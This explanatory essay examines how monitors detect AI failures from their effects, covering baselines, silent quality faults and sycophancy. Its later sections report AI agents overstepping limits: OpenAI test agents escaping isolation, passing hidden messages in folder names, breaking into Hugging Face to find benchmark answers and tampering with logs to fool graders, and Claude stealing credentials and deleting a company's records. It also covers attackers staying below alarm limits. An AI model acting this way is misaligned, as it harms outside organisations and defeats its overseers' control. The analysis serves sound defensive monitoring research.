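The company may not know whether an incident occurred during the supposedly clean period used for its baseline. Suppose an agent was already scanning outside servers during 30% of the hours used for the new-host baseline, adding 20 hosts each time. The measured average rises from 40 to 46 and the standard deviation from 10 to 13.6. An alarm limit two standard deviations above the average then rises from 60 to 73, and the monitor misses about 90% of such incident hours instead of 50%. If the scanning went on throughout the baseline period, the limit would be 80, the monitor would miss 98% of the hours with scanning, and the most noticeable change in the count would come when the scanning stopped.

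A baseline drawn from a year of an organisation's records may often be contaminated by an incident. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents. Half had confirmed or suspected that an agent in their organisation did something unintended or unauthorised in the past year.

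In OpenAI's tests in the spring of 2026, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, according to Help Net Security's account of a METR investigation. The agents had devised this method by June, before the attack on Hugging Face in July, so a baseline fitted to their June traffic would probably have treated the message board as normal.

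Statistical remedies work best when the hours affected by an incident differ sharply from normal ones. If an agent contacts 200 extra hosts in 10% of the baseline hours, the average rises from 40 to 60, but the median rises only to about 41. In the milder example of 20 extra hosts in 30% of the hours, the median rises to 45 and the average to 46, so using the median hardly helps. The Farrington algorithm's weighting has the same limitation. For mild contamination, the company needs other evidence of whether the baseline period was clean, such as a review of the agents' transcripts or a comparison of their connections with those their tasks required.

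### When people act on a prediction

When a model warns nurses that a hospital patient is likely to deteriorate, the nurses may treat the patient early, and the patient may recover. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records, and more data can't solve this problem.

Suppose that before nurses began to act on the model's warnings, 30% of flagged patients deteriorated. Early treatment now prevents half of those cases, so only 15% deteriorate. A monitor that compares this with the old 30% would raise an alarm, although the model is as accurate as before and the patients are better off. But the model could also have become less accurate, so that only 20% of flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment. If treatment prevented a quarter of those cases, the rate would again be 15%. The hospital can't tell from the outcomes alone which has happened.

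Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). The better a model and the treatment work, the faster the model appears to deteriorate. Retraining it on the new records may make this worse. Patients of this kind usually recover in those records, so the retrained model may rate them as low-risk, and nurses may then no longer treat them early. The paper recommends including the treatments in the model, so that it can estimate outcomes with and without them.

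Another remedy is to withhold the response in a few randomly chosen cases. A hospital could rarely justify this if the treatment works, but a company often can when the stakes are small. If a fraud model blocks 5,000 refunds a month, averaging $20 each, the company could pay a random 2% of them anyway. That would cost at most $2,000 a month and show how many of the blocked requests were genuine.

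Effect-based monitors of AI agents can miss errors that people correct early. If staff start finding and reversing wrong refunds before customers notice, complaints will fall even though the agents make as many mistakes as before. A company that uses complaints to measure its agents' error rate therefore has to count the reversals too.

### Damage below the alarm limit

Some harmful effects never leave the normal range, even when the baseline is accurate. This can happen by accident, but it is most serious when an attacker knows the baseline and deliberately stays within it. Detection rates can't be used to compare monitors against such an attacker, because every monitor's rate is zero by definition.

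Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed a different comparison. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the monitor, and measure two quantities at each threshold:

- the greatest deviation from safe operation that the attacker can cause per unit of time without an alarm
- the average time between false alarms when there is no attack

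If two monitors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows less undetected damage. The company can therefore state the worst loss it will accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Urbina and colleagues used this measure on a small water-treatment plant, on recorded traffic from a large American water utility and on a simulated power grid. In all three, monitors that added up deviations over time, as Page's rule does, generally limited the damage better than monitors that judged each reading separately. In the treatment plant, attackers tried to make a tank overflow. Judging readings separately prevented the overflow only with thresholds so low that they caused many false alarms. Adding up deviations prevented it with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. Most of the earlier research that Urbina and colleagues reviewed had judged readings separately.

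The purchasing agents show why accumulation helps. An alarm limit $3,000 above a fixed baseline gives a false alarm about every two years, but excess spending of almost $3,000 a day can go undetected. Page's rule with d = 1 and a threshold of 5 gives slightly fewer false alarms, and any steady excess above $500 a day will eventually trigger it. An accidental failure is unlikely to be better hidden than one designed to escape notice, so these figures also give a rough upper limit on the damage from accidents.

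A better description of normal behaviour also reduces undetected damage. In the treatment plant, an undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage equipment when the monitor used the most accurate model of the plant, but less than three minutes when it used either of two simpler models. Models that combined related sensors did better than models of single sensors. But the monitor can't limit the damage if the attacker controls every sensor and control, because the readings can then look normal whatever happens in the plant. For AI agents, this means taking measurements from records the agents can't change, such as the bank's own list of payments.

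### Whether AI agents have a stable normal

Employees mostly work regular hours and use the same few programs, and security teams have built their baselines around those habits. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security chief at the vendor Exabeam argues that agents are different because they may legitimately work at three in the morning or contact dozens of services within seconds. In the Salt Labs survey, 77% of respondents said their agents chain actions in sequences that no single team designed in advance.

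If a company needs eight weeks of records for a baseline and replaces its underlying model every thirteen weeks, each model's baseline will be ready for only the last five weeks of that model's use. Until then, the company has to rely on the previous model's baseline, which may not fit the new one.

In a 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, 46% of security professionals called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal for AI agents. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports a sample of 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, so it has an interest in showing that companies need help.

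The survey answers are also hard to reconcile. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior while they're still defining normal* reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at the same task. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by software identities, a group that includes agents, than by people. But roughly half had baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. The survey measured confidence and nobody tested the baselines, so it is better evidence that practice varies widely than that half of all agent baselines fail.

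Part of the difficulty is organisational. Patricia Titus, a security chief at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies often don't know which agents they have or who is responsible for them, because the agents were in use before the controls were. Titus recommends listing all agents and giving each an owner to define what is normal for it.

Whether there is a stable baseline also depends on what the company measures. The order in which an agent uses its tools may change with every task, so a baseline for it would soon be out of date. But each refund should still match a real order, and each payment should go to an approved supplier, whichever model the agent uses. Totals across hundreds of agents are often steadier than any one agent's record, although a single agent's failure is harder to see in a total. Monitoring effects therefore has an advantage over monitoring actions when the agents'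 methods change but the purpose of their work doesn't. That advantage is lost when the purpose changes too, as when the company moves its agents from buying supplies to researching new markets.

### Sommer and Paxson's critique

Doubts about baselines long predate AI agents. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why hardly anyone used machine learning to find unusual network traffic in practice, despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble past examples than at finding new kinds of attack. Ordinary traffic varies enormously, so much of what looks unusual is harmless, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. A detector may also flag something as abnormal without showing what it means for the organisation. Researchers also lacked realistic data for testing their detectors. Sommer and Paxson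 advised them to look for a narrow, clearly defined kind of attack and to find out what their detectors were really responding to, but did not reject anomaly detection itself.

Later work has addressed some of these problems. Language models can now explain what seems to have happened in a flagged session, and some statistical tests respond only to harmful change. Urbina and colleagues' measure lets a company compare monitors without a collection of past attacks, but the measure still requires an accurate model of the system and a clear definition of damage.

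Anomaly detection also seems to be in wide use now. More than 81% of respondents to Abnormal AI's survey said their organisations rely on it to a major or extensive degree. But errors still take up a lot of time. Just over half of respondents said it typically takes at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly. The obstacles they named most often to using baselines more widely were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity.

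## Failures whose effects are weak or scattered

A monitor with an accurate baseline still misses a failure whose effects are smaller than normal variation. It can also miss a failure that harms many people slightly, if they report it to different places or don't report it at all. Records from Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, suggest that AI services are harder to monitor than other software.

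Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with those in its other cloud services:

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
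| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |

The people who found incidents include Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. Badly set thresholds alone are unlikely to explain the first two rows, because a higher threshold would leave more incidents for people to find but also reduce false alarms. The AI services' monitors were apparently worse at distinguishing failures from normal operation.

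Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. Microsoft was still developing or previewing 45.9% of the AI services. Its engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and the monitors were less varied. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, so it can't detect a model that answers every call, but badly. Users often reported those cases. In 14.5% of the severe incidents the researchers examined closely, the model gave poor answers or a content filter malfunctioned. For example, a faulty processor could make a model produce gibberish.

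The 11.0% figure means that the monitors' precision was 89%, but it doesn't show how often they raised false alarms in normal hours. The study also leaves out any failure that nobody noticed, so the monitors may have missed more than 38.3%. The data come from one company at a time when many of its AI services were new.

Newer figures look better, but they cover failures that should be the easiest to detect automatically. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 severe incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025 and lists an error code, such as a server failure or a timeout, for each one. Monitors detected 74% of the incidents before customers reported them, but customers were first to report about a quarter. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute some delays to lenient thresholds and to services with little traffic. Their results show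 little about wrong answers that arrive without an error.

Nobody knows how common those silent failures are. *FailureAtlas* argues that bug trackers and reliability statistics contain too few of them, because engineers mostly fix what their monitors flag. *Ekka* (2026) still found 90 in the bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 53% of 36 public AI incidents as silent. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 68%, and the classification counts some kinds of failure as silent by definition.

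### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in the company's servers made its Claude models give worse answers for several weeks:

| Fault | Began | Models | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Servers occasionally produced stray characters or obvious errors in code | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
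| A software bug sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 and 12 September |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent.

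On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic divided work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints had jumped on the 29th, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a change that seemed ordinary. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's status page, announced that the company had identified the root causes and deployed a fix for each.

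The complaints were also hard to interpret because three faults were producing different symptoms at different rates, which made the reports look like random deterioration. During the first, a routing fault, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users got many bad answers while others got none. Customers who reached Claude through other companies were much less likely to encounter this fault, which peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

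Anthropic's safeguards before release included benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and trials with small groups of users. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback.

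Suppose that 80% of normal answers pass a test, but only 60% of answers from the wrong servers do. When 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the overall pass rate falls from 80% to 79.84%. Anthropic would have to test about 250,000 answers to distinguish a drop that small from noise, using twice the standard error as the threshold. When the share of requests going to the wrong servers peaks at 16%, the drop is 3.2 percentage points, and about 600 answers would be enough. If Anthropic tested answers from the wrong servers separately, it would need about 16.

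Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and to run them continuously on the systems that customers use. Running them there matters because a test on a correctly configured server can't reveal a routing error. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment and said it would build tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. It still considers users' reports necessary.

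### Dilution

Anthropic's early complaints were hard to notice because most users had no problem. If a fault affects 1% of users and doubles the rate at which they complain, total complaints rise by only 1%:

99% × 1 + 1% × 2 = 101% of the normal total

In general, the percentage rise in total complaints equals the share of users affected multiplied by the percentage increase in their complaint rate. If a fault affects 1% of users, they would have to complain 11 times as often as usual to raise total complaints by 10%.

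Suppose a company has a million users and normally gets 1,000 complaints a day. If complaints are independent, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 32. In practice, news stories and product launches raise the standard deviation, perhaps to 100. The table uses the delay formula to estimate how long the company would take to detect a lasting fault that doubles the complaint rate of the users it affects, with one false alarm every 1,000 days.

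| Users affected | Extra complaints a day | Delay with a normal variation of 32 | Delay with a normal variation of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 140 days | Nearly 4 years |
| 5% | 50 | 6 days | 55 days |
| 20% | 200 | 1 day | 4 days |

The company can detect the smallest fault much sooner if it counts the affected users' complaints separately. Suppose it sorts users into 100 equal groups by the server that answers them, and the fault affects exactly one group. That group's complaints rise from 10 a day to 20. Because the company now watches 100 counts, it needs a stricter threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same, but it would still detect the fault in about three days instead of 140.

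This works only when the fault is concentrated in some of the groups. If the company sorted users by country and the fault affected 1% of users in every country, each country's complaints would rise by 1% and the fault would be even harder to detect than in the total. The company also has to know which group a complaint belongs to. Anthropic knew complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to link them to its recent changes. A public post about a bad answer rarely shows which server produced the answer.

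### More quality faults in 2026

Something similar happened the next spring. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another decline to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning before an answer, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.
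- On 26 March it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to write less, including a limit of 25 words between tool calls. This made its programming worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

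Each change affected different users on a different schedule, and the early complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The forgetting bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers looking for it. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation in a broader set, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop.

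The forgetting bug probably had a second effect that was easier to measure. Each time the program discarded reasoning, it also could not reuse stored results from earlier requests and had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. A monitor that tracked how much text resumed sessions processed might therefore have detected the bug before anyone could show that the answers were worse. The increase would have been harder to see in figures for all sessions combined.

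Users also gathered their own evidence. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's findings, but the analysis shows what users can contribute when they keep detailed records of an agent's actions as well as the results.

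Anthropic's new remedies include having more staff use the public version of the product, testing every change to the model's standing instructions more broadly, and releasing risky changes gradually. Its 2025 remedies had focused on the servers that run the models, but those servers worked normally this time. Wu found a similar pattern when auditing 15 silent failures in a much smaller system. The existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but checks added afterwards would have largely blocked 13 from recurring.

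### When a failure improves the ratings

Complaints at least increase when something goes wrong, but other measures of users' reactions can look favorable. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's evaluations had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, comparing the ratings and habits of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it.

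Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The company launched the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The ratings were a poor check partly because OpenAI had also used them in training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A company that trains a model to earn good ratings can't treat those ratings as independent evidence that the model is working well.

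An alarm for low ratings can't detect a failure that raises them, wherever the threshold is set. Suppose 80% of ratings are normally positive, with a daily standard deviation of one percentage point. An alarm that sounds below 78% will go off on about 2.3% of normal days. If a sycophantic update raises the average to 82%, the chance of an alarm falls to about one day in 30,000. Moving the threshold closer to 80% would mostly add false alarms. The company could also set an alarm for unusual rises, but it would flag real improvements too, so someone would have to read the answers to find out why people liked them.

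The same thing can happen with measurements of a model's output. In a 100-turn test of GPT-4o mini, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* found that accuracy fell from 61% to 8% while a score for answer stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor that treated stability as a sign of quality would have rated the less accurate answers higher.

OpenAI still noticed the sycophancy quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day. The problem was probably easier to notice than Anthropic's because the update went to all users of the model, so unaffected users didn't dilute the signals. But the scale also increased the possible harm, since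 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when ratings and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early. Most of these steps check the model's behaviour directly. Detecting sycophancy from its effects would require measuring something that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether people later regretted following the model's advice, and that could take months.

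### Harm spread across many organisations

All these failures happened at companies that could, in principle, collect the evidence. But when many organisations use the same AI system, each may see too little of the harm to recognise it.

Suppose 500 employers use the same program to screen job applications, and it wrongly rejects ten qualified people at each. Of those 5,000 people, 2,500 suspect that something went wrong, 500 of them suspect the program, and 50 of those complain. If each person complains to the employer, about 90% of the employers receive no complaint and almost all the rest receive only one, whereas an office that received all 50 might see the pattern.

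Public incident databases could fill part of this gap. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for reports of AI harm, while the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also accept submissions from the public. The AI Incident Database encourages submissions with a leaderboard. But if journalists cover one complaint in a hundred, there is only about a 40% chance that at least one of the 50 complaints about the screening program will appear in the news.

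The number of entries is also a poor baseline because it depends on news coverage. A scandal may prompt journalists to look for similar cases, and the count will rise even if the harm does not. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to count a failure that recurs or affects many deployments of a model. The screening program could count as one incident, 500 or 5,000, and any threshold based on the number of incidents would depend on that choice.

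Harm can also continue for years before anyone connects the cases. Bajaj includes the example of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, in use from 1999. It reported false shortfalls that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Auditors examined the accounts but treated Horizon's figures as correct, so a false shortfall looked like evidence against the person running the branch. Horizon was conventional software, but AI systems that keep records could fail in the same way.

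Sometimes the evidence lies outside the AI industry. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites that spread Russian disinformation so that AI models would learn it. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the wider campaign, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed it.

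### Escalating ongoing harm

A company or regulator that receives reports of scattered harm must still decide when to act on them. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a cyberattack, but less well for harms that were individually small.

One remedy is to assess related cases together. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One image might score only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but millions together could score 4 or 5. Under existing AI laws, incidents are mostly assessed one at a time, whereas EU rules already require financial companies to combine computer failures that share a cause.

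Grouping works less well for harm with no clear beginning or end, which Gomez and colleagues call a standing condition. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, though this doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused them. If any harm of this kind required escalation, the alarm would be constant, but a system that counted only sudden events would miss it.

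Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when the harm exceeds a set tolerance. Banks already do something similar with fraud: they expect some losses, compare them with a baseline and escalate when the losses pass a limit. For AI, the proposal has three steps:

1. Developers and regulators agree on categories of harm. OpenAI's mental health categories overlap with what Anthropic calls "disempowerment potential", but the two are too different to combine.
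2. Developers measure each category continuously. So far they have mostly published occasional studies.
3. Regulators set the changes that require a report, such as a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase or the crossing of a fixed limit.

The order matters because, without shared definitions, a developer would in effect choose its own baseline. Developers also hold most of the data and have the least incentive to report problems, which Gomez and colleagues see as a reason to make reporting mandatory. Their test used only ten incidents and relied on the researchers' judgment. It exposed the problem of standing conditions but did not test the proposed solution.

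Measuring such rare harm would be difficult even for a willing developer. Suppose a classifier finds every affected user but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If 0.07% of users were affected, it would flag about 0.17% of users, most of them wrongly. If the share affected rose by a fifth, the share flagged would rise by only about 8%, and a slight increase in the classifier's false alarm rate could produce the same result. The developer would have to keep checking samples by hand to tell whether harm or false alarms had increased.

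As with the purchasing agents' spending, a baseline updated with each new reading could hide slow growth in the harm, so regulators would also need a fixed one. But using a fixed baseline means treating the original level of harm as tolerable, so regulators would first have to decide whether it is.

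## Who notices an AI agent's intrusion first, and how late

An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers should be easier to detect from its effects than a model whose answers get slightly worse. It runs commands, copies files and uses stolen passwords on machines whose owners usually keep security records. Several such intrusions came to light in 2026, and the published accounts give enough dates to compare who noticed them and when. Sometimes months passed between noticing an intrusion and tracing it to an AI agent.

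### Hugging Face's weekend alarm

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they escaped through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to look for them.

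OpenAI's technical report dates the first theft from Hugging Face's production servers to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when an agent used a specially built dataset file to make a server return its own passwords and settings. The agents ran their first command on a server at 16:07 that day, and within 13 hours they had administrative access to several groups of servers. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access.

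Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to separate serious security signals from everyday noise. The system flagged the compromise by connecting several of these signals. It could observe only what the agents did on Hugging Face's machines, so it was an effect-based monitor. The team had cut the agents off by Monday afternoon, so the alarm came less than 58 hours after the first theft.

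Hugging Face's staff should have been alerted sooner. Summaries of the company's fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026), disagree about what went wrong. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the system had combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the alert's priority or page the staff on call. According to noze, the signals were never combined during the attack. Hatagale's version fits better with Hugging Face's own statement that connecting the signals exposed the intrusion, and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* gives the same account. In both versions, the alert's priority was too low. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

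The agents' early probing was harder to catch. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, explains in an article for the security training organisation SANS that each probe looked minor and fell below the threshold for escalation. Adding up weak evidence over time, as Page's rule does, might have caught the probes, but it would also have counted harmless oddities.

According to noze's daily figures, the agents had taken about 12,600 of their 17,600 recorded actions by the end of Saturday. Paging someone that night would have been too late to protect the first passwords, but it would have come before the agents copied a 731-megabyte private benchmark file on Sunday and four private code repositories early on Monday.

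Hatagale suggests testing other monitors on the recorded attack. A company would replay the actions, note which one first triggers an alarm, and check whether the same alarm sounds during ordinary work. Counting the delay in actions makes sense for agents that work much faster than people. However, about 4,900 of the recorded actions count as effect lag, because the agents took them on 9 and 10 July, before they had stolen anything from the production servers. Many of those actions took place on other people's machines, where Hugging Face could not have detected them.

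### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble long before Hugging Face did. In May its agents began using Artifactory as an unauthorised message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI then received three relevant security alerts:

| Alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
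| 27 June: a scan for open connections on the research network | Agents in an ExploitGym test were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other machines | Let the test continue |
| 5 July: an alert after Artifactory stopped working | Someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw |
| 19 July: unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Agents in an ExploitGym test had broken into OpenAI's own research servers | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

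These alerts came from monitoring OpenAI's network and servers, and none required reading an agent's reasoning. The alert on 27 June was correct, and responders traced it to the right test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a scan may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability.

The first theft from Hugging Face came two weeks after that alert. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the theft, because agents in later tests carried it out, but following up on the message board might have. The responders in June knew about the board, but the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of it or its importance when they dealt with the outage in July. OpenAI repaired Artifactory and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and rebuilt the message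 board, this time writing messages in folder names.

A slow response can do as much harm as slow detection. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first attempt to stop the tests, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from OpenAI's storage and took full control of a server.

OpenAI now expects the teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, uncertainty on 27 June would have stopped the test. The rule will also interrupt legitimate tests whenever a false alarm takes longer than 30 minutes to explain, which is probably a minor drawback when the tests involve agents trained to hack.

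OpenAI believes that the monitor it now uses to read models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company was not using the monitor on these tests. This is evidence for direct monitoring, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what the agents had done, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

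The agents' records would at least have been usable. Models sometimes tampered with their message logs to hide cheating from automated graders, but none of the attempts OpenAI found changed the logs its monitors read.

### How the two companies matched their evidence

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

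OpenAI's alert on 19 July initially seemed unrelated. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own records. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a conference talk by OpenAI and identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised its agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

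Tracing the intrusion took nine days from the first theft, including four days after Hugging Face made it public. The server address was a clue to OpenAI's involvement but would not have proved it, because the agents also attacked from machines whose owners had nothing to do with the test. The companies therefore needed to compare their records.

Satter, Seetharaman and Cai gave a slightly different sequence in an early news report, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. They reported that the companies first communicated about the hack around 20 July, and they could not establish why OpenAI had started searching its logs. OpenAI disputed unspecified parts of the story. Its later technical report describes an earlier contact, on 17 July, and the alert that prompted the search. In both accounts, OpenAI recognised its role only after Hugging Face's announcement.

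Even with both companies' records, the timing of some events remains uncertain. On 9 July the agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI dates the first confirmed full control of that program's environment to 11:34 UTC, while noze puts it at 04:01. Because these times differ by more than seven hours, detection delay can't be calculated reliably to the nearest hour here.

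The reconstruction also depended on evidence that victims don't usually get. During its response, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the environment they had taken over. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it matched these logs with records from its own platform. Much of the agents' data was encrypted. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face later recovered by working out the encryption.

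*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models refused much of this analysis because it involved attack code, so Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. Hugging Face estimates that the work then took hours instead of the usual days. Lee reports that the company still rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because scattered benchmark code looked like real malicious software.

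Another company had gathered evidence while the attack was under way. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article sponsored by a security vendor, describes how the company's monitoring identified two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were leaving tools and stolen files, and automatically retrieved 510 of the 544 objects it listed. The evidence was public on 11 July, but someone still had to recognise what it was and connect it to OpenAI.

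### Intrusions the victims had not noticed

The three incidents that Anthropic found in its July review had begun as early as April. Anthropic notified its testing partner Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July. By the time Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Some of the effects were conspicuous. In one incident Claude downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, although it isn't clear whether that company was one of the two that Anthropic had reached. In another, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. Internet scans are so common that few owners would investigate one, and no complaint had alerted Anthropic or Irregular before the review.

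Two victims are too few to show how often companies notice such intrusions. Even if 70% of companies noticed them, there would be a 9% chance that two chosen at random would both miss them. These two were also not a random sample, because a search for unknown incidents is more likely to find victims that noticed nothing. A victim that noticed the attack and traced it to Anthropic would have revealed the incident earlier.

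Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. One was a malware scanner at a security company. Claude's code stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to enter more of the company's infrastructure.

PyPI's systems removed a dangerous package, as they were built to do. They had no access to the agent's instructions and apparently led nobody to Claude. Anthropic later found the incident in its transcripts and informed PyPI. An effect-based monitor can therefore end one kind of harm quickly without identifying the agent that caused it.

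Anthropic's transcripts recorded which model had acted, so the company could trace each incident as soon as it found it. But nobody had looked, so the earliest of the three incidents went undiscovered for 12 to 16 weeks, and the fourth, from January, for six to eight months.

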